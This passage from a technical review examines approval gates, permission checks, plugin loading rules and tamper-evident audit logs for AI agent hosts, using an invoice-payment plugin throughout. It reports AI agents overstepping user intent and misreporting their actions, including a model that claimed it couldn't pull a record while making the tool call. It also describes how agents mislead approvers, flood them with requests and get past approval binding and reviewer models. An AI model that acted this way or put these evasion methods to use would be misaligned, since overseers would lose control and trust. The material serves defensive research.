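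The researchers marked 32 results as their own judgements from code or documentation and left them out of their counts.

| Property | What it requires | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | The agent can't produce, answer or alter the approval | Counted as failing wherever approval code runs in the agent's own process | By definition |
| Binding | The host carries out exactly the approved action | 3 pass, 1 partly, 4 fail | Measured |
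| Freshness and single use | The approval expires and works once | 2 pass, 5 partly | Measured |
| Trusted display | Trusted code builds what the person sees, and different actions look different | 9 partly | Judgement |
| Outside proof | A third party can verify which action the user's device signed | 11 fail | Judgement |
| Limited scope | A standing approval covers only what its limits allow | Not in the audit | None |
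| Flood resistance | The agent can't win by asking again and again | 7 fail | Measured |

The four binding failures occurred in LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and CrewAI. In the first three, someone who could resume a paused run or supply its history could change what the agent did after approval. In CrewAI, a later hook could alter arguments that an earlier hook had approved. The researchers rated the CrewAI failure as low severity, but it matters for any host that lets plugins add hooks. An earlier report described Agno's problem in versions up to 3.0.9, and Kodathala and colleagues reproduced it in 3.1.3, the latest version they tested.

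The five partial results for single use have the same cause. Each runtime records a used approval only in the run's saved state, so restoring an older copy of that state makes the approval usable again.

These failures concern what the runtimes provide by default, and developers can fix several of the gaps in their own applications. The researchers didn't test Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Paperclip.

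The MCP Python SDK passed the binding test because the tool's arguments stay on the server, but this offers little protection from a hostile server. MCP also lets a server request input from the user through a form. In a separate test, a server sent identical forms for two payments to different accounts, one of 10 and one of 10,000, and both went through after the user's side accepted. The MCP specification already directs sensitive requests to another mode. A host shouldn't accept an answer to a plugin's own form as approval for a payment.

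### What the approver sees

Tying an approval to an action doesn't help if the agent misdescribes the action. The researchers replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack through their gateway. In each one, the agent claimed to be doing what the user wanted, and a simulated approver compared the description of the action with the task. 54% of the attacks succeeded when the agent wrote the description, compared with 3% when the gateway built it from the actual request.

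The gateway's card still displayed the agent's explanation, and the improvement disappeared when the simulated approver trusted that explanation. Removing it lowered the success rate to 5%. For payments, it seems safest to leave the agent's text off the card.

The researchers also used 15 language models as approvers. These models refused 30% of harmful actions when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the gateway's card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless actions, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without those refusals, the rate would be about 2%.

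Asking for approval on a separate phone made no measurable difference, but none of the attacks tampered with the host's display. A phone is more useful if the plugin's worker runs outside a sandbox, because the worker might then be able to alter the host.

All the approvers were simulations or language models, so these figures don't show how often a bookkeeper would notice a false payee.

### Can verified skills ask less often?

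Metere argues that if a host asks about every irreversible action, people soon start approving automatically. Metere proposes examining skills before they run and asking less often about those that pass.

In Metere's trust schema, a skill consists of its content, a manifest and a signature over both. The manifest states how sensitive the skill is, which capabilities it needs, who signed it, its version and its verification level. Neither the agent nor the host can raise that level during a session. The level determines when the host asks:

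| Level | What somebody has established | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing, even if the skill has a valid signature | The host asks every time |
| Declared | A trusted signer has read the skill and vouches that it stays within its listed capabilities | Listed actions proceed, and the host asks about others |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests with agents that try to cause damage | As above, and the host ends the session if its log doesn't match what happened |
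| Formal | A computer-checked proof covers the skill's behaviour | As for tested skills |

Elsewhere in the paper, the host refuses unlisted actions outright. "Asking" needn't involve a person, because the company can use a written policy or a remote service instead.

The log check is the paper's two-way correctness criterion. After a run, every change in the outside world must match an action logged as approved and executed, and every action logged that way must match a change. The check reveals actions that bypassed approval, invented log entries, silent failures and actions that hit the wrong target.

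The criterion compares only the type of action and its target. If the bookkeeper approved 4,200 euros and the plugin paid 6,200 to the same account, the log would still pass, a limit Metere acknowledges. A host that makes payments therefore needs the digest comparison as well.

Metere, of the company Enclawed, based the scheme on working open-source software called enclawed. In 27,000 simulated runs, the criterion caught every planted fault and raised no false alarms, but the faults were the four kinds that the comparison catches by design. A rule, rather than a person, approved every irreversible action in these runs. In a second test, with 9,724 messages written by language models, the open-source version blocked 76.3% of the hostile messages and none of the harmless ones. Metere attributes the misses to messages that weren't really attacks.

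Nobody has yet used the formal level, and Metere didn't test whether people are more attentive when verified skills require approval less often. The argument also depends on a skill continuing to behave as it did in testing, which Pirch and colleagues give reason to doubt.

The scheme is a reasonable way to cut prompts about files, but it is too permissive for payments. A "declared" invoice plugin that listed payments among its capabilities could make them without asking the bookkeeper.

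### How often people approve without reading

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. By August the figure was 97%. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports a rate of 97.1% for Amazon's coding agent Kiro. Most of the requests were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that people aren't reading the prompts.

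A controlled test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives better evidence. Each of the 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to welcome the result, since it supported a product change.

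Surveys give a milder picture. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), about 48% of 107 software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% of 203 developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code, the share was still 61%.

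Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful about approvals. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Wu and colleagues found that the difference remained after they accounted for how much people used agents, but the survey can't show what caused it.

Poorly written approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect. A user asked to approve `python3 setup.py` learns almost nothing about what the script will do. A payment prompt can be much clearer, because the bookkeeper mostly needs to know the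 amount and the payee.

### Vendors turn to automatic approval

OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon have responded by letting a second model review actions. OpenAI introduced its version for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions. The sandbox contains 9,280 of them, which need no review. The second model reviews the other 720 and refuses seven, and in three of those cases Codex stops to ask the user. Codex interrupts people about 200 times less often than before.

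The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their testers still managed to mislead the reviewer, and they don't expect this kind of system to offer guarantees.

Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August. Its reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. Kiro followed in November with a reviewer that approves routine actions, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers uncertain cases to the user.

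These reviewers have particular trouble determining what the user has agreed to. In March, Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as approval for the action. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

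That mistake would be serious for an invoice plugin. If the bookkeeper wrote "deal with the paper supplier" that morning, an automatic reviewer might treat that as consent to pay 4,200 euros. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Few prompts or a prompt every time?

The argument for asking for approval rarely is that each prompt makes people pay less attention to the next. Too many prompts can also lead people to turn off the protection. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 13.4% of Kiro sessions in a one-week sample started with every tool trusted.

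But users who see fewer prompts may also block fewer unwanted actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and then saw about 11 prompts each. The group with rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided every time.

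Most of this came from people's approvals rather than their rules. People chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions when prompted. For instance, 61% of those asked approved an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass, compared with 32% in the group that decided on everything. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, although Yan didn't test that explanation. The session was also short, so it gives little evidence about fatigue over months.

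People seem to pay attention when a decision is worth their time. Claude Code users reject 39% of proposed plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

The two views conflict less than they appear to, because the evidence of fatigue comes mostly from routine coding commands. A sandbox can make most of those prompts unnecessary without anyone judging the commands. The invoice plugin could then fetch invoices and compare them with purchase orders without prompting anyone, but ask the bookkeeper to approve every payment. An automatic reviewer could check each payment first and block suspicious ones, but it shouldn't be able to approve any on the bookkeeper's behalf.

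The host also has to stop a plugin from repeating requests until the bookkeeper gives in. It can allow one pending request at a time and lock the plugin out after several refusals. In the simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, limits like these reduced the success rate of such attacks from 100% to between 45% and 60%. Because that is still high, the host should also tell an administrator about repeated requests.

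Asking for approval of every payment is impractical for a company that pays 200 invoices a day. The bookkeeper could instead approve a batch, with one digest covering the whole list, so that changing any payment would invalidate the approval. A standing approval for one supplier would save more work but is riskier. In the same simulations, offering standing approvals eliminated one type of attack when the approver was fairly attentive, but raised its success rate from 30% to 70% when the approver was careless, because one click also covered later actions. If the company uses standing approvals, each should name one account and have a spending limit and an end date. The host should apply the limit to the total of all payments, so that the plugin can't get around a 5,000-euro limit by making ten payments of 600 euros.

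## Do the original permissions still hold after an update or on another host?

When the bookkeeper approves a payment, the host records the plugin's version and package digest, so an update cancels any approval not yet used. Standing permissions usually last longer. An administrator grants them for one version on one host, but they may stay in force after the publisher rewrites the code.

Moving to another host can also remove a restriction, because hosts ignore one another's folders. Suppose the invoice plugin's publisher used GitHub's folder, `com.github.copilot/`, for a hook that blocks payments above 5,000 euros. If the company installed the same package on another host, the payment tool could still work, but without the limit.

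Context7 lost a harmless rule this way. Gules explains that Context7's Cursor plugin has an always-on rule, which the portable format can't include. The portable plugin puts those instructions in the skill's description instead.

### How a host reads an Agent Plugins package

The `$schema` field in each package identifies the one version of the specification that the package follows. The value looks like a web address, but Agent Plugins forbids hosts from fetching a schema while they load a plugin, so the host uses the value to choose among rules it already has. The host rejects the plugin unless it supports that version or explicitly treats it as compatible with one it supports.

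The host then checks the rest of `plugin.json` and looks for components. It confines each failure to the smallest possible part of the plugin, following the rules in Agent Plugins' *Loading and discovery*.

| Problem | What the host must do |
|---|---|
| `plugin.json` has no version identifier, or an unsupported one | Reject the plugin |
| The plugin's name breaks the rules, or a standard field has the wrong type | Reject the plugin |
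| `plugin.json` has an unknown top-level field | Report the field, ignore it and continue |
| `mcp.json` names a different version from `plugin.json` | Disable the plugin's MCP servers and load its skills |
| One skill has an invalid format | Skip that skill |
| One server's entry has an unknown field | Skip that server |
| One server fails to start or sign in | Load everything else |

The version identifier lets the maintainers safely add permissions later. If a future version defined a permission field, a host that knew only version 1.0 would have to reject packages written for the new version rather than run them without the restriction. But authors who want to reach every host have a reason to keep targeting 1.0 and add the field anyway.

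The identifier doesn't work this way everywhere. SchemaStore's (2026) schema for Claude Code's own manifest describes `$schema` as "ignored at load time".

### A permission that the host doesn't recognise

Suppose the publisher offers `pay_invoice` through a local MCP server, so that more hosts can run it, and adds a list of permitted addresses to the manifest (with the identifier shortened):

```
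{
  "$schema": ".../1.0.0/plugin.schema.json",
  "name": "invoice-plugin",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "permissions": { "network": ["api.ledger.example"] }
}
```

Version 1.0 doesn't define a `permissions` field. A conforming host must report the field, ignore it and load the plugin. The server then starts with whatever network access the host normally gives to plugins, which may be unlimited.

The result depends on where the publisher writes the list:

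| Place | What a conforming host does | Effect on the invoice plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Top level of `plugin.json` | Reports and ignores it | Payments work without the restriction |
| Another host's section of `extensions` | Ignores it, with no duty to report it | Payments work without the restriction, perhaps with no warning |
| The server's entry in `mcp.json` | Skips the server | The payment tool is unavailable |

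Only the entry in `mcp.json` fails closed. The publisher can't use this, because even a host that could enforce the list would have to skip the server.

The format has no way to mark a field as essential. In the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, an issuer can mark an extension as critical, and software that doesn't recognise the extension must reject the certificate. A similar mark would let an honest publisher keep a payment plugin off hosts that can't restrict it, but a hostile publisher would leave the mark out, so the host's own default limits matter more.

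### When to load part of a plugin

Agent Plugins uses partial loading because a plugin "should not become entirely unusable because one server is unavailable". That is reasonable for most plugins. A package with ten skills for writing reports shouldn't stop working because one skill has a formatting error. Error reports are meant to make such failures visible, but the specification only recommends reporting broken skills and servers.

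Partial loading is risky when one component acts as a check on another. If `check-invoice` has a formatting error, the host must skip it but still load the server that offers `pay_invoice`, so the agent can request payments without the skill's checks. Installing more plugins could also hide `check-invoice` from the model. Sahu cites a host that limits its list of skills to 2% of the model's context window and silently omits any that don't fit.

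Strict loading creates a different problem because it can stop newer plugins from running on older hosts. According to Anthropic's *Plugins reference*, Claude Code drops unknown top-level fields but refuses to load a plugin that has an unknown key in certain nested settings. Anthropic later let plugin authors give users a fixed list of choices for a setting. Any plugin that uses this feature fails to load on versions before 2.1.271, so adding this small convenience locks out users who haven't updated Claude Code.

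OpenClaw combines the two approaches. According to its *v2026.8.1* release notes, the host can quarantine one broken plugin while the others keep running. It stops activation if the configuration is invalid, ownership is ambiguous, or it can't verify stored state. OpenClaw also says that when its developers test their own releases, they allow certain metadata gaps in packages up to version 2026.4.25 but fail newer packages with the same gaps.

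For the invoice plugin, the host should refuse to offer `pay_invoice` if `check-invoice` didn't load. The host can't infer this dependency from the package, so an administrator would have to record it. The specification leaves trust policy to hosts, so withholding a tool on an administrator's instructions is probably compatible with its loading rules.

### AgentPluginZoo

In September 2026, few public plugins conformed to the standard. Sahu collected 68,072 plugin bundles from 30,655 public GitHub repositories and called the collection AgentPluginZoo. In an early sample, found by searching for one vendor's manifest, 89% of the bundles used that vendor's directory. Sahu therefore used several kinds of search to find repositories, then listed every file in each one and looked for anything laid out like a plugin. Sahu checked the manifests against the official schema with a standard validator.

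| Result | Share of bundles |
|---|---|
| Valid under version 1.0.0 | 6.2% |
| Would load on a conforming host as written | 6.4% |
| Would load after the author added a correct `$schema` line | 96.6% |
| Would then load with at least one field discarded | 40.2% |

One missing line causes most of the failures, which Sahu finds encouraging, but adding it has a drawback for permissions. A conforming host currently rejects most of these plugins. With the line added, it would load them and, in about 40% of cases, discard something the plugin's author wrote.

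Many of the discarded fields are probably harmless to lose. The most common are `skills` and `mcpServers`, which mostly repeat what the package's layout already shows. But `hooks` is also among the most common, and a hook may block a dangerous command. Sahu doesn't report how many discarded fields restrict anything, so we can't tell from the study how often hosts would drop a safeguard.

A package's manifest can also differ from one host to another. Sahu found 9,857 bundles with more than one manifest and compared the manifests in a random sample of 3,998. Their content differed in 95.6% of the sample, and the plugin's name differed in 7.3%. Some differences are unavoidable because vendors' formats have different fields, but a reviewer who reads one manifest may not know what another host will load.

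Conformance is rising. It was 3.2% for bundles in repositories created before the standard's publication and 19.9% for those in newer repositories.

### Two plugins with the same name for a tool

Sahu also collected the names of skills, agents, commands and hooks. Of the 31,901 bundles that contained any of these, 81% shared at least one name with another plugin. Copies within one organisation explain little of this, because 74% shared a name with a plugin from a different owner. Plugins from 300 owners used the name `code-reviewer`.

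The risk to a typical user is much lower than 81%, because a collision matters only if the same person installs both plugins. Sahu didn't measure which plugins people install together.

The count doesn't include MCP tools, but their names can collide too. Suppose the company installs a travel-expenses plugin that also offers a tool called `pay_invoice`. When the agent calls `pay_invoice` for invoice 1187, the host must choose between two servers. If it chooses the wrong one, the expenses plugin receives the invoice number, the amount and the payee. If the host stores permissions under the tool's name alone, the expenses plugin also inherits whatever the administrator granted to the invoice plugin. A hostile publisher could choose the name to get that data or those permissions.

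Version 1.0 has no rule for resolving collisions, and hosts handle them differently:

- Claude Code adds the plugin's name, so an agent called `reviewer` becomes `deploy-tools:reviewer`.
- OpenClaw reports conflicting tool names and tells the administrator to choose one owner or rename the tools.
- Paperclip refuses to choose when two plugins claim the same page address.
- GitLab documented a rule, quoted by Sahu, under which its software used "the first one it encounters".

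Name collisions can also mislead an administrator. The OpenClaw release notes list a fix for a bug that made the inspection command load the wrong plugin when names collided.

Sahu wants the standard to adopt a rule for conflicts and combined names like Claude Code's. Open Plugin, the earlier draft, had a section on namespacing. But when someone proposed portable component names for Agent Plugins, the working group called their absence "an intentional omission" and argued fixed collision rules would impose too much on host developers. Sahu points out that the same two plugins can therefore behave differently on different hosts.

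Combined names would help the agent reach the right tool, but they wouldn't be enough for permissions, because several publishers can call their plugin `invoice-plugin`. Claude Code's validator rejects names that imitate Anthropic's own plugins, but Claude Code still installs and loads plugins with those names. A host should tie each permission to one installation, identified by its source and digest.

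### Comparing permissions at an upgrade

When a plugin's publisher releases a new version, Paperclip compares the capabilities in the new manifest with those the operator approved. If the new version requests the same capabilities or fewer, Paperclip upgrades the plugin and starts it. If it requests more, Paperclip marks the plugin `upgrade_pending` and keeps its worker stopped until an operator reviews the list and clicks Enable.

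This prevents a plugin from quietly gaining capabilities, but it also pressures the operator to approve the update. The plugin stays offline until they do, and the only alternatives in Paperclip's guide are to leave it offline or uninstall it. If invoices are piling up, clicking Enable is the quickest way to get the plugin working again. An operator might also click it out of habit, because the same button restarts a plugin after an ordinary crash. It would be better to keep the old version running while the new one awaits approval.

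The comparison also needs to be detailed, because checking only for a general network permission would miss a second address. Source code on Docs.rs shows a more precise comparison that lists new network hosts, file paths and environment variables, and flags newly added shell access.

clawpatrol, a gateway that checks plugins' network connections, records the approved addresses and blocks an upgrade that adds to them. It accepts the addresses in the first version automatically, so this check protects only against later changes. Plugins that need full access to the machine require explicit approval, and require it again after every upgrade. That is sensible because no list of permissions limits what such a plugin can do.

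### Installing a plugin without enabling it

*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis et al., 2026) proposes a stricter process for security teams at financial institutions. Each plugin, called a pack, has a signed manifest that lists the tools and data it needs. The host refuses to install a pack that is unsigned or requests more than the operator's registered limits allow. If a pack makes new requests within those limits, an operator can install it but can't enable it without a recorded approval. If an upgrade makes new requests, a named person must approve it and give a written justification.

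An administrator can therefore examine the exact files on the company's own system before the code runs. An operator in a hurry also can't approve anything beyond the limits set in advance. Fatouros and colleagues published this design in May 2026 with a plan for testing it, but haven't carried out the tests.

OpenClaw's *Plugins CLI* lists a `--no-enable` option for installing a plugin without turning it on, and an `--accept-capabilities` option for consenting to its permissions. A company should keep `--accept-capabilities` out of its automated scripts, because a script could then accept permissions that nobody has reviewed.

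### New behaviour under old permissions

Comparing permissions between versions misses new behaviour that the old permissions already allow. Suppose version 1.5.0 of the invoice plugin requests the same permissions as 1.4.0, but its worker now copies purchase orders into notes on the accounting service. Paperclip would install and start it without asking anyone. The comparison would also miss a new line in the `check-invoice` skill, because capabilities don't describe a skill's instructions to the model.

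Fatouros and colleagues record a hash of the manifest at each upgrade. That hash wouldn't change if the publisher altered only the worker's code, unless the manifest also listed file digests.

A user's old settings can enable new code. In Claude Code, a saved choice to enable a plugin persists through updates. If an author adds a risky feature and sets the new release to start disabled, it still starts enabled for users who had already chosen to enable the plugin. A new version can also name another plugin as a dependency, and Claude Code enables that plugin even if its author set it to start disabled.

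The host's version also matters because older copies of Claude Code lack the proxy's address check, so a plugin with the same permissions can reach more addresses on them. Anthropic lets organisations set a minimum and maximum version of Claude Code, and a copy outside that range exits at startup.

Asking for approval whenever the package's digest changes would catch every change to its files. This seems worth the effort for a payment plugin with a few releases a year. But if users had dozens of skills that change every week, they would probably start approving without reading, and limits on file and network access enforced outside the skills would protect them better.

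### Returning to an earlier version

During a plugin update, OpenClaw finishes existing work on the old version and moves new work over only after the replacement has loaded. If a live reload fails, it restores the old version. This helps when the new version won't start, but a hostile version will probably start normally.

Restoring the old package doesn't undo changes to the plugin's saved data. Agent Plugins requires hosts to preserve a plugin's data folder through updates, and suggests that plugins use it for installed libraries and generated code. A hostile version 1.5.0 could alter a library in that folder. If the company then returned to 1.4.0, every file in the package would match its approved digest, but the old worker could still load the altered library.

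To prevent this, the host can copy the data folder before each update and restore it along with the package. The plugin would lose anything it had saved since the copy and might fetch some invoices twice.

Attackers can also use rollback by getting a host to install an old version with a known flaw. The host can't rely on version numbers to detect this, because Agent Plugins only recommends a numbering scheme and forbids hosts from rejecting a plugin for ignoring it. The host needs its own list of approved digests, and an administrator has to remove versions that are no longer safe.

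An older version of a plugin may need a permission that a newer one dropped. The plugin system Phials stores the exact set of approved permissions and can require a review whenever a version's permissions differ from that set, even if the only change is a removal. This adds some unnecessary reviews but makes it harder for an old permission to return unnoticed.

### Version 2 of the invoice plugin asks to read email

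In version 2.0.0, the publisher adds a feature that looks for invoices in the company's email. The host downloads the package, verifies its files and compares the permissions before running any of the new code:

```
                   1.4.0                2.0.0
purchase orders    read                 read
network            api.ledger.example   api.ledger.example
secret             ledger-key           ledger-key
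payments           ask every time       ask every time
email              none                 read                 new
```

The host installs 2.0.0 but leaves it disabled, so the new worker doesn't start and the new skill doesn't reach the model. Version 1.4.0 keeps running, and the bookkeeper can still use it to pay the 4,200 euros for invoice 1187.

The administrator has to consider how the new permission combines with the old ones. Email access would make the plugin's "lethal trifecta" more dangerous, because anyone can send the company a message. The administrator could reduce the risk by having suppliers send invoices to a separate mailbox and letting the plugin read only that one. If the plugin requires access to all the company's email, the company should probably stay on 1.4.0 as long as the publisher keeps fixing that version's security flaws.

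If the administrator approves the new version, the host ties that approval to the digest of 2.0.0. The approval shouldn't carry over to another host where the company uses the plugin. That host may ignore the email entry in the manifest, and if it lets plugins read email by default, withholding the permission would have no effect. The administrator needs to find out what that host enforces before enabling 2.0.0 there.

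## What record should a refused action leave?

To confirm that the host blocked the changed payment for invoice 1187, the company's auditor needs a *denial record*, which is stored evidence of what the plugin asked for, which rule refused it, and that the host carried nothing out. The administrator's report that no money left the account is not enough. A working check would produce that result, but so would a worker that never asked for the payment or an accounting service that was down. The money may also have gone out by a route that nobody recorded.

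The record of a refused action needs more than the model's own account. In one test from *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to pull a patient's full record without submitting an access request. The model replied that it couldn't, but the log shows it made the tool call in the same turn.

### Four outcomes that can look the same

| Outcome | What happened | Example with invoice 1187 |
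|---|---|---|
| Denied | A check refused the request, and the host didn't start the action | The amount differs from the approved one |
| Failed | The host allowed the action, but something else stopped it | The accounting service rejects the account number |
| Not attempted | No request reached the check | The worker crashed before asking |
| Unknown | The action may have started, and the host can't tell how it ended | The connection drops just after the host sends the payment |

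Only a denial is evidence that the check works, and it covers only one request made through one route. The worker might still get the same result without going through the host.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a research runtime that avoids recording unknown outcomes as failures by saving what it is about to do before it contacts an outside service. If the runtime crashes, it may later conclude that the action never began only if it can establish that it hadn't yet contacted the service. A timeout or a missing reply never counts as evidence of this. Without such evidence, the outcome stays unknown, and the runtime doesn't repeat the action on its own.

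Receipts can also be misleading. Wang (2026), in *ZeroGate*, tested a gate that saves a receipt whenever it lets an action through. In one test, Wang stopped the program after the gate saved the receipt but before the program sent anything. The receipt survived, although the action hadn't happened yet. The service in front of the storage system returned "not found", but it had searched only its own records, not the storage. Wang's test program then completed the action from the saved request. For a payment, the best evidence is therefore the accounting service's list of payments.

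### The record for the changed payment

For the request that raised the amount from 4,200 to 6,200 euros, the host could write this (the values are invented, and the digests and account number are shortened):

```
sequence     212
time         2026-12-03 14:45:07 UTC
plugin       invoice plugin 1.4.0, package 9f2c...
requester    the plugin's worker, for the bookkeeper
boundary     high-risk approval
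operation    pay_invoice
  invoice    1187
  amount     620000 euro cents
  pay to     account ...4471
rule         payment must match its approval, version 7
outcome      denied
reason       approval_digest_mismatch
approval     58 (approved 71c4..., requested e09b...)
effect       host sent nothing to api.ledger.example
```

The sequence number makes a missing record visible, which a timestamp can't do. The package digest identifies the exact code that made the request.

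The record should include the refused operation's arguments. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a draft internet standard for agent authorization requires logs to include the requested action but doesn't require details such as the recipient. A record containing only "pay_invoice denied" would not show that the amount had changed.

Rules change, so the record also needs to identify the version that applied. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) stores a hash of the full rule set with each decision. Someone can then rerun an old request under the rules that applied at the time and check whether the decision is the same.

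A *reason code* is a short, fixed identifier that software can act on, unlike an error message, whose wording may change. The code should identify the check that caused the refusal. In the system tested in *RuntimeTickets* (2026), a skill needs both a permission from the host and a "ticket" that selects that permission. The gate recorded the same raw reason whichever was missing, although an administrator would handle the two cases differently. The researchers therefore had to work out the cause of each of 1,473 refusals afterwards. The host had never granted the permission in 798 of them, and a ticket rule was responsible for the other 675.

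One request can break several rules. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests running the checks in a fixed order and taking the code from the first one that fails, so the same request always gets the same code. Because the code identifies only the first failure, an administrator who fixes that problem may then run into the next one.

The last line of the record covers only what the host did, because at 14:45 the host has no data on what the accounting service will show afterwards. A few minutes later, it can query the service for any payments on invoice 1187 and add the result as a new record that refers to record 212. It shouldn't edit the old record.

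The host should save the record before it answers the plugin, because a crash between the two steps could otherwise leave a refusal with no trace. floegence's ReDevPlugin does this when a person rejects a dangerous action. It removes the pending request and stores the evidence before the plugin receives the code `PLUGIN_CONFIRMATION_REJECTED`.

Above all, the record must leave out secret values, because companies often copy logs into monitoring systems that many people can read. The record of a refused request for `payroll-key` should include that reference but never the key itself. A plain digest of a short password is little safer than the password, because anyone can compute the digests of likely passwords and compare them. Zhu and colleagues ban credentials from every field of the record, including error text, and advise against storing full requests or raw error traces, which often contain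 private data.

### One refusal at each boundary

The earlier examples would leave these records, with invented reason codes:

| Boundary | Refused request | Reason code | Where to confirm that nothing happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package integrity | Load version 1.4.0 with a changed skill | `package_digest_mismatch` | The system's process list shows no worker for that package |
| Worker permissions | Start a text-recognition program | `process_start_denied` | The operating system's log shows no new program |
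| Network | Connect to `files.collect.example` | `destination_not_listed` | The proxy's log shows no name lookup or outgoing connection |
| Secrets | Resolve `payroll-key` | `secret_not_granted` | The secret store's log shows no read of that key |
| Interface | Pay invoice 1187 from the panel without an approval | `approval_missing` | The accounting service lists no payment |
| High-risk approval | Pay 6,200 euros under an approval for 4,200 | `approval_digest_mismatch` | The accounting service lists no payment |
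| Compatibility | Enable version 2.0.0, which adds email access | `new_permission_unapproved` | The mail server shows no login by the plugin |

The worker may try to start the program directly instead of requesting it through the host. An operating-system sandbox can block this attempt without notifying the host, so the company also has to collect the sandbox's log.

### Linking the records in a hash chain

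A *hash chain* makes later changes to a log visible. Each record gets a hash computed from its own contents and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

H is a digest method such as SHA-256. Here are three records from that afternoon, again with invented values:

```
211  14:40  bookkeeper approves payment 58
     h(211) = H(h(210), record 211)  = 4be1...
212  14:45  host refuses the changed payment
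     h(212) = H(4be1..., record 212) = c07d...
213  14:45  host cancels approval 58
     h(213) = H(c07d..., record 213) = 93fa...
```

If somebody changes the amount in record 212 to 420000, its hash is no longer `c07d...`. They could store the new hash, but record 213 would then fail the check, because its hash depends on the old one. Deleting or moving record 212 breaks the chain in the same way. Because the records are numbered, the log checker can also distinguish a missing record from an altered one.

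Deleting records from the end of the log doesn't break the hash chain. If someone deletes records 212 and 213, the log ends at 211 and every remaining hash is still correct. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also warn that anyone with full control of the log can rewrite the entire history and recompute all the hashes.

To prevent both, the host can regularly send the newest hash to someone the company doesn't control. If the auditor received `93fa...` at 15:00, the company can't later change those three records and still produce the same hash. It could still rewrite records added since it last sent a hash, so sending hashes more often gives better protection. Signing the records also helps, as long as the person who keeps the log doesn't hold the signing key.

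*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) periodically puts such hashes on a blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also uses a blockchain, on the grounds that people must still trust the operator if the operator alone runs the log. For one company with one auditor, emailing the hashes to the auditor every hour would do much the same job and be far simpler.

### Records that nobody wrote

A hash chain protects only the records it contains, so Zhao separates integrity (nobody has altered the recorded entries) from completeness (the log contains every event). An auditor cannot detect an unrecorded event from the log alone.

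Zhao's remedy is to compare the log with a record that the agent doesn't write. A claim about many actions can then receive one of three verdicts. One confirmed violation *contradicts* the claim. To *support* it, the auditor needs evidence that the records cover every action and that each action followed the rule. Otherwise, the claim is *undecidable*.

In Zhao's constructed example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email with an attachment. The claim is false because the mail server delivered one such email for which the authorization server had no approval. For another email, the authorization server's log for that hour had been lost, so no one could determine whether a person had approved it.

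The company can do the same for payments by applying Metere's two-way check to the host's log and the accounting service's list.

This comparison finds unrecorded payments but not unrecorded refusals, because a refusal leaves nothing at the accounting service. To detect missing refusals, the host can number each request and log the number before deciding whether to allow it. A number with no recorded outcome then points to a crash or a suppressed record. If the host can't write to the log, it should refuse the request.

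The plugin must not be able to write to the log or delete from it. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the US standards institute NIST has called for logs that agents can't tamper with. In a host like Paperclip, where a worker can probably reach the server's files, that means sending the records to another machine.

### Testing a boundary

A log from ordinary use may contain no refusals simply because nobody tried anything forbidden. A *negative test* makes the attempt on purpose. For the payment check, a tester could connect the host to a copy of the accounting service that holds no real money, then:

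1. approve a payment of 4,200 euros, let the plugin make it, and confirm that it appears in the copy;
2. approve another payment of 4,200 euros, but have the plugin request 6,200;
3. check that the host refused with `approval_digest_mismatch` and saved a record;
4. check that the copy contains no second payment;
5. approve and make one more ordinary payment.

The two ordinary payments are controls. Without them, a disconnected accounting service or a host that refused everything would pass the test, since no money would move. The reason code matters too, because a refusal for an expired login wouldn't show that the host compares amounts. The check for an effect follows the same principle as TrustProbe, which counted an attack only if it visibly changed something.

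A test is more informative when the forbidden attempt differs only slightly from the control. ReDevPlugin's network tests include addresses that the host must allow and others that it must block, such as private addresses written in a less common format. The platform's Go and Rust components run the same cases, so a test fails if they behave differently.

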